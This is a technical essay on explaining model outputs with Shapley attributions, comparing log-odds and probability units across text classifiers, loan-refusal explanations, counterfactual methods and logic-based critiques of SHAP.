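Delaunay studied typed decision models, a new kind of language model that gives a probability for each answer on a fixed list instead of writing text. For example, a model might take a patient's notes and give a probability for each level of urgency. The Shapley attributions then measure how much each word in the notes contributed to the output. These models often give their top answer a probability above 0.95.

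At that level, saturation can hide the effect of removing a word. In the earlier example of two redundant cues, removing one lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8 but the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943. This is 38% of the distance to an even chance in log-odds, but only 9% in probability.

The same thing happened with one of Delaunay's test notes, which described a man with sudden facial droop and slurred speech and mentioned that he wore glasses for reading. A model gave a 98.7% probability that he needed immediate care, and deleting any single word changed this by less than one percentage point. A method that deletes words one at a time therefore ranked "glasses" as the third most important word.

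Shapley values are less vulnerable to saturation because they also measure what a word adds when most other words are missing and the probability may be far from 1. The five largest probability attributions were for "slurred", "ambulance", "sudden", "emergency" and "droop", in that order. The same five words had the largest log-odds attributions, but the three signs of a stroke ("slurred", "sudden" and "droop") ranked above "ambulance" and "emergency".

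For the log-odds version, Delaunay used the value function

$$v(S) = \ln\frac{\tilde p(S)}{1-\tilde p(S)}, \qquad \tilde p(S) = \min\bigl(\max(p(S),\,0.0001),\,0.9999\bigr)$$

Here $p(S)$ is the probability of the model's original answer when the text contains only the words in $S$. The second formula clips probabilities that are too close to 0 or 1, which keeps the log-odds between −9.21 and 9.21. With more than two possible answers, the log-odds compare the original answer with all the others combined.

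For the loan applicant, much of the difference between log-odds and probability attributions came from what the lender averaged. Delaunay's experiment compares only the units, because deleting a word gives one shortened text and one probability, with nothing to average.

### Small differences on natural text

The main test used 100 texts. Sixty were pairs of sentences, for which the model judged whether one sentence followed from the other, and the other 40 were synthetic emergency notes. Delaunay estimated each explanation from 512 subsets of the words and used the same model outputs for both units, so neither had the advantage of a better sample.

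Delaunay scored the explanations by their comprehensiveness. To calculate it, Delaunay deleted the words with the largest attributions, from the top 1% up to the top 50%, and averaged the fall in the probability of the original answer. A larger fall means that the explanation gave large attributions to words the model relied on. Delaunay also calculated a version that uses the fall in log-odds.

For all six decision models, the probability attributions produced a fall in probability that was 0.001 to 0.014 larger, and the log-odds attributions produced a fall in log-odds that was about 1% larger. None of these differences was statistically significant. For Qwen3.5-4B, a general-purpose language model, the probability attributions produced the larger fall in both probability and log-odds.

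The pattern looks different when one separates the tasks. Delaunay reports these results for the smallest Tev1 model, which has 0.8 billion parameters:

| Task | Fall in probability, using probability attributions | Fall in probability, using log-odds attributions | Fall in log-odds, using probability attributions | Fall in log-odds, using log-odds attributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, three answers | 0.658 | 0.664 | 4.709 | 4.927 |
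| Sentence pairs, yes or no | 0.563 | 0.497 | 4.992 | 4.806 |
| Emergency notes, three answers | 0.453 | 0.446 | 2.868 | 2.811 |
| Emergency notes, yes or no | 0.422 | 0.445 | 2.462 | 2.681 |

Within each task, the same attributions did better on both measures. Attributions in each unit did better on the measure in that unit only when the results were combined across tasks, because the two measures weight the gains and losses differently. Which attributions did better therefore depended more on the task than on whether their unit matched the measure's.

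Log-odds attributions did worst on the yes-or-no questions about sentence pairs, where the outputs were less saturated. Delaunay's explanation is that the probability was often close to zero when most words were missing. Log-odds exaggerate differences near zero too. A rise from 0.01% to 1% changes the log-odds by about as much as a rise from 50% to 99%, so a few nearly empty texts can strongly influence the attributions.

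The stroke note was also unusually favourable to log-odds. Across all emergency notes that the small Tev1 model classified correctly, about 48% to 49% of the top-ranked words came from sentences with real clinical signs, whichever unit Delaunay used.

### Can a faithfulness score choose the unit?

Comprehensiveness is one of many faithfulness scores, which measure how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does with a particular input. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove that three common scores can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, and conclude that the choice of score is not neutral. The scores they discuss can use either the model's probability or its logit, so anyone applying one must also choose a unit.

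The choice between log-odds and probability as the output can determine the result in advance. One of the three scores, infidelity, is the squared error from using the explanation to predict how the output changes when the inputs change slightly. The coefficients of a logit model predict every change in log-odds exactly, so they get a perfect score if the output is in log-odds. No fixed set of coefficients can do that for probability, because the same change in income has different effects on different applicants. Chen and colleagues' LendingClub test gave log-odds explanations a similar built-in advantage, because it measured falls in log-odds after replacing inputs with their averages.

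Even a score in probability need not favour probability attributions, because the result also depends on how one removes an input. In the running example, the applicant's attributions are 1 and 1 on the index and 0.282 and 0.195 in probability. Removing one input at a time has these effects:

| How the test removes an input | Output | Fall without income | Fall without savings |
|---|---|---|---|
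| Replace it with its average | Index | 1 | 1 |
| Replace it with its average | Probability | 0.136 | 0.136 |
| Average the output over its possible values | Probability | 0.305 | 0.217 |

The second test uses probabilities, but it gives the two inputs equal importance, as the index does. Only the third test ranks income first, because it treats the missing input as uncertain, as the probability attributions do.

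Some scores, such as comprehensiveness, use only the ranking of the inputs. For these scores, switching between probability and log-odds can reverse which of two explanations scores better only after averaging over several texts or several numbers of deleted words. Suppose we take two explanations of the same answer and delete the top five words from each ranking in turn. The deletion that leaves the lower probability also leaves the lower log-odds, so the same explanation scores better in both units, unless clipping makes the log-odds equal and produces a tie.

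For example, suppose a model gives its answer a probability of 0.99 for each of two texts. Deleting the words chosen by method A lowers the probability to 0.3 for both texts. Deleting the words chosen by method B lowers it to 0.7 for the first text and 0.0005 for the second. Method A has the larger average fall in probability (0.69 compared with 0.64), but method B has the larger average fall in log-odds (8.0 compared with 5.4) because the log-odds fall so far for the second text.

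*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends using several different scores and reporting where they disagree. This is good advice, but if all the scores use the same unit, comparing them won't reveal a bias towards that unit. Delaunay reports comprehensiveness in both probability and log-odds, which is more informative.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that such disagreements have no purely technical solution. An explanation is accurate only if what it claims is true, and a list of attributions doesn't specify the claim. The analyst has to decide what the explanation should claim based on how people will use it, then choose a matching score. If a lender wants to know what changed its expected losses, the score should measure changes in probability. The analyst can then use a faithfulness score to compare two ways of estimating those attributions, but not to show that the lender should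 have wanted log-odds instead.

### Planted rules

Delaunay's other test avoids part of this problem, because the right answer has no unit. Delaunay added a rule to the question, such as an instruction to classify a patient as needing immediate care if the note mentions the code word "saffron". The notes described minor complaints, so a model that followed the rule must have relied on the code word. Some rules required any one of two or three code words, and others required both of two.

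Delaunay explained only the answers in which the model had followed the rule, and checked whether the code words had the largest attributions. The share of top-ranked words that were code words was almost the same for both units. When the rule required either of two code words, the share was 98.2% for probability attributions and 98.8% for log-odds attributions. It was 96.8% for both units when the rule required any of three words, and 97.0% and 96.4% respectively when it required both of two words. Deleting one word at a time gave only 64% when either of two words was enough, because deleting one code word leaves the other in place.

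The units differed more when Delaunay tried to recover the rule itself. Ordinary attributions can't distinguish "either word" from "both words", because the two code words get similar credit under both rules. Their interaction can. In a text that otherwise contains the words in $T$, the interaction of words $a$ and $b$ is

$$v(T \cup \{a,b\}) - v(T \cup \{a\}) - v(T \cup \{b\}) + v(T)$$

The interaction between two words is negative if they are redundant and positive if they work only together. Delaunay took the five words with the largest attributions and averaged the interaction of each pair over all subsets of the other three. A result counted as correct if the code words had the strongest interactions and the signs were right.

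| Rule | Answers explained | Correct in probability | Correct in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two words | 81 | 87.7% | 97.5% |
| Any of three words | 80 | 82.5% | 96.3% |
| Both of two words | 79 | 100% | 91.1% |

Log-odds did better on the redundant words and worse on the joint ones, and all three differences were statistically significant. But the numbers are small. Log-odds gained 8 answers on the first rule and 11 on the second, and lost 7 on the third. The second row comes from only nine different notes.

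The shape of the logistic curve can explain both results. Suppose a note has log-odds of −3 without a code word and 4 with one or both code words. The interaction of the two code words is then −7 in log-odds and −0.93 in probability. If an ordinary symptom adds 2 to the log-odds with or without a code word, it has no interaction with the code word in log-odds.

In probability, the symptom raises the chance of immediate care from 5% to 27% without the code word, but only from 98.2% to 99.8% with it. The interaction is −0.21, so the symptom looks partly redundant. The probability curve is flat near 100%, so any two words that favour the same answer can look redundant there. The true pair therefore stands out less in probability than in log-odds.

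When the rule requires both words, most of the shortened texts have probabilities near 0. Suppose the probability is 0.05% with neither code word, 5% with one and 98% with both. The interaction is 0.88 in probability but only 2.2 in log-odds, because the first code word alone accounts for about 40% of the total rise in log-odds.

Now suppose two unrelated words together raise the probability from 0.05% to 0.5%, while either alone does nothing. This difference of less than half a percentage point is meaningless, but the interaction in log-odds is 2.3. Ranking pairs by log-odds would therefore select the wrong one. Delaunay attributes the errors to noise from clipping probabilities near zero. Clipping may contribute, but log-odds would magnify differences between tiny probabilities even without it.

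Saturation doesn't fully explain the benefit of log-odds. Qwen3.5-4B's outputs were just as saturated, but log-odds gave no advantage on redundant words for that model. Delaunay suggests that the benefit may depend on how decision models produce their probabilities.

Given these results, an analyst seems to need to know the type of rule before choosing a unit. Delaunay solves this by running the model on four very short texts: one with both suspected code words, two with one word each, and one with neither. The interaction across these four texts had the correct sign in 98% to 100% of cases, in either unit. The analyst can then use log-odds for redundant words and probability for joint ones. But Delaunay gave this test the true code words, while most of the errors in the table came from choosing the wrong pair. An analyst would therefore first have to find the right words using the ordinary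 attributions.

Delaunay also asked four other language models to use the explanations to predict a decision model's answers to 55 texts. The signs of the interactions, which show how the words combined, mattered more than the unit. Adding them raised the accuracy of the best model from 80% to 98%, whether they came from probability or log-odds. Another model improved from 75% with no explanation to 91% with signs from probability and 96% with signs from log-odds. The other two improved little or not at all.

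### What people can predict from coefficients

Dervovic and colleagues illustrate the problem with logit coefficients using two people, Alice and Bob, whose risks of a bad outcome are 10% and 25%. Increasing an input by one unit adds 1.61 to each person's log-odds, which multiplies their odds by five. Alice's risk rises by about 26 percentage points and Bob's by 37.5, so only Bob crosses the 50% threshold for high risk.

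Linearised additive models, the alternative that Dervovic and colleagues tested, avoid this difference by using a straight line that stops at 0 and 1:

$$\hat p = \min\!\left(1,\ \max\!\left(0,\ \tfrac{1}{2} + \frac{\eta}{5.2}\right)\right)$$

Here $\eta$ is the log-odds from the original model, which needs no retraining. *Rethinking Log Odds* derives the constant by minimising the total squared difference from the logistic curve. Dividing a coefficient by 5.2 converts it to a change in probability, so the input that adds 1.61 to the log-odds adds 31 percentage points for both Alice and Bob, as long as the resulting probability stays between 0 and 1.

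Dervovic and colleagues invited 101 AI researchers and practitioners at JP Morgan to take part in their test with readers. Of the 46 who responded, 36 completed the training examples and answered enough questions for the analysis. Participants predicted whether the outputs of a small logit model and its linearised version would rise or fall after one input changed. They chose the size of each change from four options between 0.05 and 0.3, or answered "don't know".

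The linearised version's advantage in correct answers was much smaller for the direction of the change (a 95% confidence interval of 3 to 16 percentage points) than for its size (23 to 50 points). This makes sense because the sign of a coefficient gives the direction in either model. When asked for the size of the change in the logit model, participants most often answered "don't know".

Participants were less enthusiastic than their scores suggest. Only one found the logit model easier to use and thirteen preferred the linearised one, but more than thirteen said neither was easier.

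The test favoured the linearised coefficients because participants had to predict a change in probability, and only those coefficients were in probability units. If the question had been about log-odds, participants could have answered it with one multiplication using the logit coefficients. The result is still useful because most people want to know the probability, but it doesn't show that people reason better in probability about every question. A fairer comparison might be to show different readers the same explanation in different units, then ask them which of two inputs mattered more or whether to approve a loan.

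Shapley values can also differ from the coefficients that participants saw, even in a linearised model. In the logit version of the running example, income and savings have equal coefficients and the applicant has equal values for both. If we linearise the model and calculate the attributions in probability, income gets about 0.29 and savings 0.21. They differ because the corners where the line meets 0 and 1 make the attributions depend on the spread of each input.

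Linearising a model also rounds any risk below about 7% to 0 and any risk above about 93% to 1. The applicant in the running example would be predicted to repay with certainty. For LendingClub loans, two of the linearised models that Dervovic and colleagues tested predicted exactly 0 or 1 about 80% of the time. The linearised models still ranked borrowers almost as well as the originals across several public credit and bankruptcy datasets. But a lender setting interest rates needs to distinguish a 6% risk of default from one of 0.1%, and the linearised model treats both as zero. Dervovic and colleagues recommend against linearising a model when such differences matter.

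### How clinicians read SHAP plots

Recent studies that test Shapley attributions with doctors compare them with other types of explanation rather than comparing one unit with another. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (Haas, Högemann and Thomas, 2026), 15 German heart-care professionals looked at three explanations of a patient's predicted risk of worsening heart failure. Twelve ranked the SHAP plot first, mainly because its bars and colours gave a quick overview.

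Many of the readers liked the plot before they understood its numbers. Several found the axis labels and units unclear, and one cardiologist said they did not know what a SHAP value was. A brief explanation resolved the confusion. The model was a random forest, which SHAP normally explains in probability units, so these readers probably had trouble with the unit that is supposed to be easier. Even when attributions are in probability units, readers need an explanation of what they measure.

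Smaller studies give similarly limited evidence. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* compared SHAP with two other methods among 10 clinicians, who favoured SHAP for its simplicity, according to Haas and colleagues. In *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery*, five clinicians gave SHAP explanations average ratings of 3.6 to 4.6 on seven questions. High ratings show that doctors find the plots acceptable, but not whether they would draw different conclusions from a plot in log-odds.

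Some medical researchers use both units. *Interpretable machine learning for self-reported reduced uncorrected visual acuity in school students* explains one student's prediction in log-odds but converts the baseline and the final prediction to probabilities. The baseline of 0.336 in log-odds corresponds to 58.3%, and the student's predicted probability is 33.9%. The attributions therefore add up to about −1.0 in log-odds, which corresponds here to a fall of about 24 percentage points.

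This keeps the attributions additive and puts the result on a familiar scale, but it doesn't show how many of the 24 points came from each input, because that depends on the starting probability. *Development and validation of a prediction model for infection* also calculates attributions in log-odds, and converts the individual contributions when readers need probabilities. A contribution of +1 adds 23 percentage points if the probability starts at 50%, but only 3 if it starts at 95%. A plot that converts each bar in turn would therefore give an input a different number of points if the bars were in a different order.

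## Explaining why an application was refused

Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) argue in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* that Shapley attributions do not explain a loan refusal well on any of the scales. They object first to attributions for the score, because an input can have a large effect on the score and none on the decision.

They give an example with three binary inputs. In lending terms, suppose that each input $A_i$ is 1 if an applicant has a certain warning sign and 0 otherwise, and that the lender calculates a risk score:

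$$A_1 + A_2 + 10A_1A_3 + 10A_2A_3$$

The lender refuses anyone who scores at least 1. An applicant with all three signs scores 22. The Shapley calculation starts from an applicant with no signs and adds them one at a time. The third sign adds nothing if it comes first, 10 if it comes second and 20 if it comes last, so its attribution is the average, 10. Each of the other two signs adds 1 if it comes before the third sign and 11 if it comes after, so each has an average of 6.

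The third sign has the largest attribution, but it can't affect the decision. It raises the score only when at least one of the other signs is present, and either of those is enough for the score to reach the threshold. Attributions for the decision itself are 1/2 for each of the other two signs and, correctly, 0 for the third.

This exact case can't happen in a logit or probit model, because the input that lowers an applicant's index most always settles the decision in at least one ordering of the inputs. Whenever a smaller input would push the index past the threshold, the largest one would too if it were added at that point instead. But a smaller input can still get credit for a refusal it didn't contribute to.

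In the running example, we can compare a refused applicant, with an income of −0.5 and savings of −0.4, to an accepted one, with an income of 0.5 and savings of 0. The index is 0.5 for the accepted applicant and −0.9 for the refused one, and savings account for 0.4 of the difference, or 29%. But the lower income is enough by itself to cause a refusal, since it would bring the index down to −0.5, and the lower savings alone would only bring it to 0.1, which still passes. The attributions for the decision are therefore −1 for income and 0 for savings.

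### Which changes would reverse the decision

Fernández-Loría and colleagues' other objection applies even to attributions for the decision. An applicant who learns that two inputs have equal attributions still doesn't know whether changing one of them would be enough to reverse the refusal. The table shows three rules a lender might use, each applied to an applicant with all three warning signs.

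| The lender refuses if the applicant has | Attributions for the refusal | What would reverse the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Sign 1 or sign 2 | ½, ½, 0 | Removing signs 1 and 2 together |
| Sign 1 and sign 2 | ½, ½, 0 | Removing either sign 1 or sign 2 |
| Exactly one of signs 1 and 2 without sign 3, or all three signs | ½, ½, 0 | Removing any one sign |

The attributions are identical, although the applicant would need different advice in each case. Under the last rule, removing the third sign would get the loan approved, even though its attribution is zero. The attribution is zero because the sign causes a refusal in two of the six orders and prevents one in two others.

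With a single comparison case, each input to a logit or probit model always pushes the decision in the same direction, so the model can't produce the last rule. It can easily produce the other two, which differ only in whether the lender's threshold is one sign or two. Delaunay's planted code words caused the same ambiguity, and the interaction between the two inputs resolves it here as well, because it is −1 when either sign is enough for a refusal and +1 when a refusal takes both.

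Fernández-Loría and colleagues propose counterfactual explanations instead. A counterfactual explanation is a set of inputs that would change the decision if they had different values, with nothing unnecessary in the set. Let $C(x)$ be the decision for an applicant with record $x$, and let $x^{(E)}$ be the same record after the analyst replaces the inputs in $E$ with chosen values, such as averages. The set $E$ explains the decision if

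$$C(x^{(E)}) \neq C(x) \quad\text{and}\quad C(x^{(E')}) = C(x) \text{ for every smaller set } E' \subset E$$

The search procedure starts with the replacements that move the score furthest towards the other decision and adds inputs to any set that doesn't yet reverse the decision. The analyst can also assign a penalty to each input so that the search favours changes that matter to the user. This can help avoid explanations such as telling a man that he would not have received a heart-attack warning if he were a woman, which is accurate but gives him nothing to act on.

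Counterfactual explanations depend only on decisions, which are the same in log-odds and probability, so they don't require a choice between the two scales. The scale can matter only in the search, where ranking candidates by the fall in score divided by cost may give a different order on each scale.

### Three case studies

The ambiguity between "either" and "both" also arose in a logistic regression trained on real loans. Fernández-Loría and colleagues used 71,938 loans from LendingClub and simulated a lender that refused anyone whose estimated chance of default exceeded 23%. For four refused loans, the requested amount had the largest attribution for the decision.

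One of these applicants had asked for $28,000, about $16,000 more than the average. Replacing that amount with the average would have reversed the refusal. Any of five other sets of changes would also have reversed it, each combining a higher income with one or two other changes, such as a longer credit history. The same inputs were most important for another applicant, but that refusal had fifteen counterfactual explanations. The only explanation the two refusals shared was the size of the loan.

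Fernández-Loría and colleagues then allowed only the loan amount and the income to vary for the second applicant. Each had an attribution of 0.5, and changing either would have been enough to reverse the refusal. If the lender had set its threshold 2.5 percentage points lower, the applicant would have had to change both, but the attributions would still have been 0.5 each.

Another case study used the pages that 587,745 Facebook users had liked. A simulated advertiser targeted people whom a model classified as likely to be over 50, including a 34-year-old who had liked 64 pages. Five runs of SHAP, each with 4,100 samples, gave different lists of the three most important pages, and only Paul McCartney's page was on all five. Getting the same three pages every time took eight times as many samples.

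The counterfactual search took a tenth of a second and found several pages, any one of which would have changed the decision if the user had not liked it. The decision was close, because the model predicted a 42% chance that the user was over 50 and the threshold was 41.1%. The lists were also unstable because the Shapley values were estimated from samples, so the instability is not evidence against exact Shapley values.

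In the third case study, a charity decided which households to write to by multiplying the predicted chance that a household would donate by the predicted amount it would give. For one household, the average size of past gifts had a negative attribution for the predicted amount, but it appeared in all six counterfactual explanations of the decision to write. Separate attributions for the two predictions couldn't explain a decision that depended on their product.

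### Two different questions

The obvious reply is that attributions and counterfactual explanations have different purposes. An attribution measures how much each input contributed to the difference between an applicant and a comparison case, while a counterfactual explanation identifies what would have had to be different for the lender to accept. Fernández-Loría and colleagues largely agree, saying that attribution methods were never designed to explain decisions. In the example with two thresholds, the loan amount and the income contributed equally both times, so 0.5 each was correct, but it wasn't much help to someone deciding whether to ask for a smaller loan.

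Counterfactual explanations have the opposite weakness. A lender can't learn from fifteen sets of inputs which problem was the most serious, or add the sets up across thousands of refusals to see what drives its refusal rate. Fernández-Loría and colleagues suggest showing only one set, chosen by a rule such as a preference for changes the applicant can make. That keeps the explanation short, but the rule, not the model, determines the choice.

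The choice of replacement values can also change the explanation. For the applicant who wanted $28,000, Fernández-Loría and colleagues replaced the averages with values predicted from accepted applicants who were similar in other ways. The requested amount was only $123 higher than predicted, while the applicant's income was $32,568 lower. The size of the loan no longer counted as a reason, which left low income as the only explanation.

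### Dividing the score shortfall

A lender that wants to rank its reasons can instead divide the applicant's shortfall in score. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, explain refusals by comparing the applicant with a reference point that the lender would accept. Sudjianto and Burakov use real applicants who only just passed as references. If $f$ is the log-odds of default, $x$ the refused applicant and $r$ a reference, the value function is

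$$v(S) = f(x_S, r_{-S}) - f(r)$$

Here the inputs in $S$ come from the refused applicant and the rest come from the reference. The attributions add up to $f(x) - f(r)$, the applicant's log-odds of default minus the reference's. The lender averages the attributions over many references. An input with a positive attribution counted against the applicant.

For a logit or probit model, this is the simple index formula with the references' average in place of the overall average. Even in a model this simple, the choice of references can change the main reason for the refusal.

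Take the running example with an intercept of 1, and an applicant who has an income and savings of −1. The index is −1, so the lender refuses. Applicants who only just pass have an index close to 0, so their income and savings add up to about −1. Incomes have four times the variance of savings, so on average four fifths of that −1 comes from income. The applicant's attributions on the index, where negative numbers count against the applicant, are:

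| Compared with | Income | Savings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Applicants who just passed | −0.2 | −0.8 | −1 |

Applicants who barely pass usually have low incomes too, so income hardly distinguishes this applicant from them, and savings become the main reason for the refusal.

Sudjianto and Burakov's simulated lender refused the riskiest 20% of applicants. They compared each refused applicant with 50 accepted applicants whose log-odds of default were at most 0.3 below the cutoff. They replaced related inputs as a group, because changing someone's balance without changing the share of credit they use would create an impossible record. The average shortfall was 1.48 in log-odds. Delinquency (late payments) was the leading reason for 57% of refusals, and revolving credit, such as credit cards, for 26%.

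As mentioned earlier, switching from random narrow passers to similar ones changed the leading reason for about a third of refusals.

The clearest case is an applicant who had an account at least 90 days overdue, had last missed a payment one month earlier, and was using 53% of a credit limit of $30,809. The attributions are in log-odds of default:

| | Random narrow passers | Similar narrow passers |
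|---|---|---|
| References with any late payments | 54% | 100% |
| References' average use of credit | 53% | 27% |
| Attribution for delinquency | 1.87 | 0.61 |
| Attribution for revolving credit | −0.07 | 1.14 |
| Attribution for age of credit history | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Total shortfall | 1.76 | 1.75 |

The random references used as much of their credit as the applicant did, so late payments explained the whole shortfall. The attribution for delinquency is larger than the total because other parts of the record counted in the applicant's favour. The similar references all had late payments too, but they used about half as much of their credit, so compared with them, the applicant's main problem was high use of revolving credit.

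Sudjianto and Burakov chose this applicant because the change was unusually large, so the example isn't typical. Both sets of attributions are accurate, and the Shapley formula provides no basis for preferring one. Random references suit a lender that wants to know how the applicant differed from people who got loans. Similar references are more useful for seeing how someone with the applicant's payment history might still have passed, but they leave out part of that history's effect because the references share it.

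The lender also has to put the attribution for a group of inputs into words in a refusal letter. "Revolving credit" could mean a high balance, a low limit or heavy use of the limit. This applicant's limit was close to the average for the similar references, and the balance was about twice theirs. That suggests heavy use, but the attribution alone can't show it. The age of the credit history is even easier to misread. The applicant's oldest account was more than 24 years old, yet its age counted against them when the references were random. Sudjianto and Burakov had built their simulation so that, among people who use much of their credit, a short history carries less risk than a long one.

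### What Regulation B requires

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, governs how lenders explain refusals. According to Nair and colleagues, it covers refusing credit on roughly the terms requested, closing an account or making its terms worse, and declining to raise a credit limit. The lender must either give the applicant specific reasons or tell them they have a right to ask for the reasons.

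According to Sudjianto and Burakov's summary of the regulation and its Official Interpretations, those reasons must relate to factors that the lender actually considered or scored. The methods described for choosing them include comparing the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score, and comparing the applicant with all applicants. Both comparisons appear in the table for the running example, where savings were the main reason in one and tied with income in the other.

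In this account, the rules concern the factors a lender names and the people it compares the applicant with, but they don't require log-odds, probability or any other scale. Sudjianto and Burakov add that the texts don't specifically address Shapley attributions for groups of inputs, so a lender can't cite the regulation as endorsing the method.

The requirement to name factors that were actually scored limits some choices. When inputs are correlated, conditional averaging can give credit to an input with a coefficient of zero, so a lender could cite a factor that its model does not use. Replacing a reference's values with the applicant's avoids this, because changing an input that the model does not use never changes the score.

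### The logic-based critique

Létoffé and colleagues object, more fundamentally, that Shapley attributions can rank irrelevant inputs above relevant ones. They call an input relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of inputs whose values guarantee the output. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) describes irrelevance as a fairly demanding condition, since the input must be missing from every such set.

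One of Létoffé and colleagues' counterexamples has only two inputs, each equally likely to be 0 or 1:

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the case being explained, both inputs are 1. Input 1 guarantees an output of 1 whatever input 2 is, so input 1 is relevant and input 2 is irrelevant. The expected output is 0.75 when neither input is known, 1 when only input 1 is known, 1.25 when only input 2 is known, and 1 when both are known. The Shapley values are therefore

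$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\bigl[(1-0.75)+(1-1.25)\bigr] = 0, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12\bigl[(1.25-0.75)+(1-1)\bigr] = 0.25$$

Input 1 guarantees the output but gets an attribution of zero. All of the attribution goes to an input that makes no difference once input 1 is known. Anyone who used these numbers to decide which input to change would choose the wrong one.

The numbers do describe the expected output correctly. Learning input 1 raises it by 0.25 if input 2 is unknown and lowers it by 0.25 if input 2 is known, so its average effect is zero. This cancellation requires an input that raises the output in some cases and lowers it in others, so the table couldn't come from a logit or probit model.

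The result also depends on which output the analyst explains. If a lender accepted any score of at least 1, it would accept three of the four rows. Either input alone would then guarantee acceptance, so both would be relevant, and each would get an attribution of 1/8 for the decision.

However, explaining a yes-or-no decision doesn't always help. Létoffé and colleagues prove that for any number of inputs from four upwards, there is a yes-or-no classifier for which an irrelevant input gets the largest Shapley attribution. Their proof doesn't establish how common such classifiers are among models that people use.

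In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026), Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva conclude that researchers should reassess the most significant findings that rest on SHAP. That seems too broad, because even the simplest attributions can fail their test. In the running example, neither income nor savings can guarantee a decision alone, so both are always relevant. Yet an applicant with exactly average income gets an attribution of zero for income on the index. Few people would call that misleading, since the income is no better or worse than expected.

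### Changing the value function

In *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024), Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva keep the Shapley formula and test several replacements for the expected output.

One replacement value function is the probability that the output stays the same, or nearly the same, when only some inputs are known. In the counterexample, this probability is 1/2 with nothing known, 1 with input 1, 1/2 with input 2 and 1 with both. Input 1 therefore gets an attribution of 1/2 and input 2 gets 0, which fixes the problem. On six small decision trees with more than two possible outputs, SHAP ranked an irrelevant input above a relevant one in 43 of the 112 possible cases, and the modified version never did.

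This fix doesn't work for yes-or-no decisions. For an accepted application, the probability that the decision stays the same equals the expected decision, so the attributions don't change. For a refused application, only their signs change.

The other main replacement is the value function described earlier, which is 1 if the known inputs guarantee the output and 0 otherwise. In the counterexample, it gives input 1 the full credit of 1 and input 2 none. Létoffé and colleagues prove that, in every model, it gives zero credit to all irrelevant inputs and only those. This is nearly true by definition, because the value function and the test of relevance use the same guarantees.

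For some types of logical circuit, a computer can calculate ordinary Shapley attributions efficiently, but calculating the guarantee-based ones is NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast in every case. The program nuSHAP therefore estimates them from a random selection of orders. Guarantees can also be hard to check, so for complex models nuSHAP checks each one only against a sample of cases.

That shortcut can fail for inputs such as income if the sample is the training data. If no one else in the data has exactly the applicant's income, the data can't contain a counterexample to the claim that this income guarantees a refusal, so the check always passes.

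Létoffé and colleagues compared nuSHAP's rankings with SHAP's on eleven datasets, using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top three inputs. The average overlap ranged from 0 for images of handwritten digits to 0.84 for irises, and was about 0.3 to 0.5 for the two logistic regressions. Létoffé and colleagues conclude that the rankings are essentially uncorrelated, which fits most of the datasets but not the irises. One would expect low overlap between two methods that measure different things, so it doesn't show which ranking is more useful.

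Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index*, criticise the guarantee-based version for giving a value of 0 to every set of inputs that falls short of a guarantee, even if one set rules out many more ways of changing the prediction than another. Their new value function counts the changes that a set rules out. It counts only changes that alter no more inputs than necessary, so the sets of altered inputs closely resemble counterfactual explanations.

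In the paper's example, knowing any two of the three inputs guarantees the prediction, so the guarantee-based attributions are 1/3 each. But changing inputs 1 and 3 together can reverse the prediction in four ways, compared with two ways for inputs 2 and 3 and one way for inputs 1 and 2. The new method splits the credit for each reversal between the inputs that have to change, so input 3 gets 43% of the total, input 1 gets 36% and input 2 gets 21%. These attributions are fast to calculate for decision trees.

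Both of these methods fix one of the problems that Fernández-Loría and colleagues found. Under the lender's third rule, where removing any one warning sign would reverse the refusal, each sign gets 1/3, so the third sign no longer gets zero. But each sign still gets 1/2 under both of the other rules, whether the lender refuses people with either of two signs or only people with both, so the applicant can't tell whether removing one would be enough.
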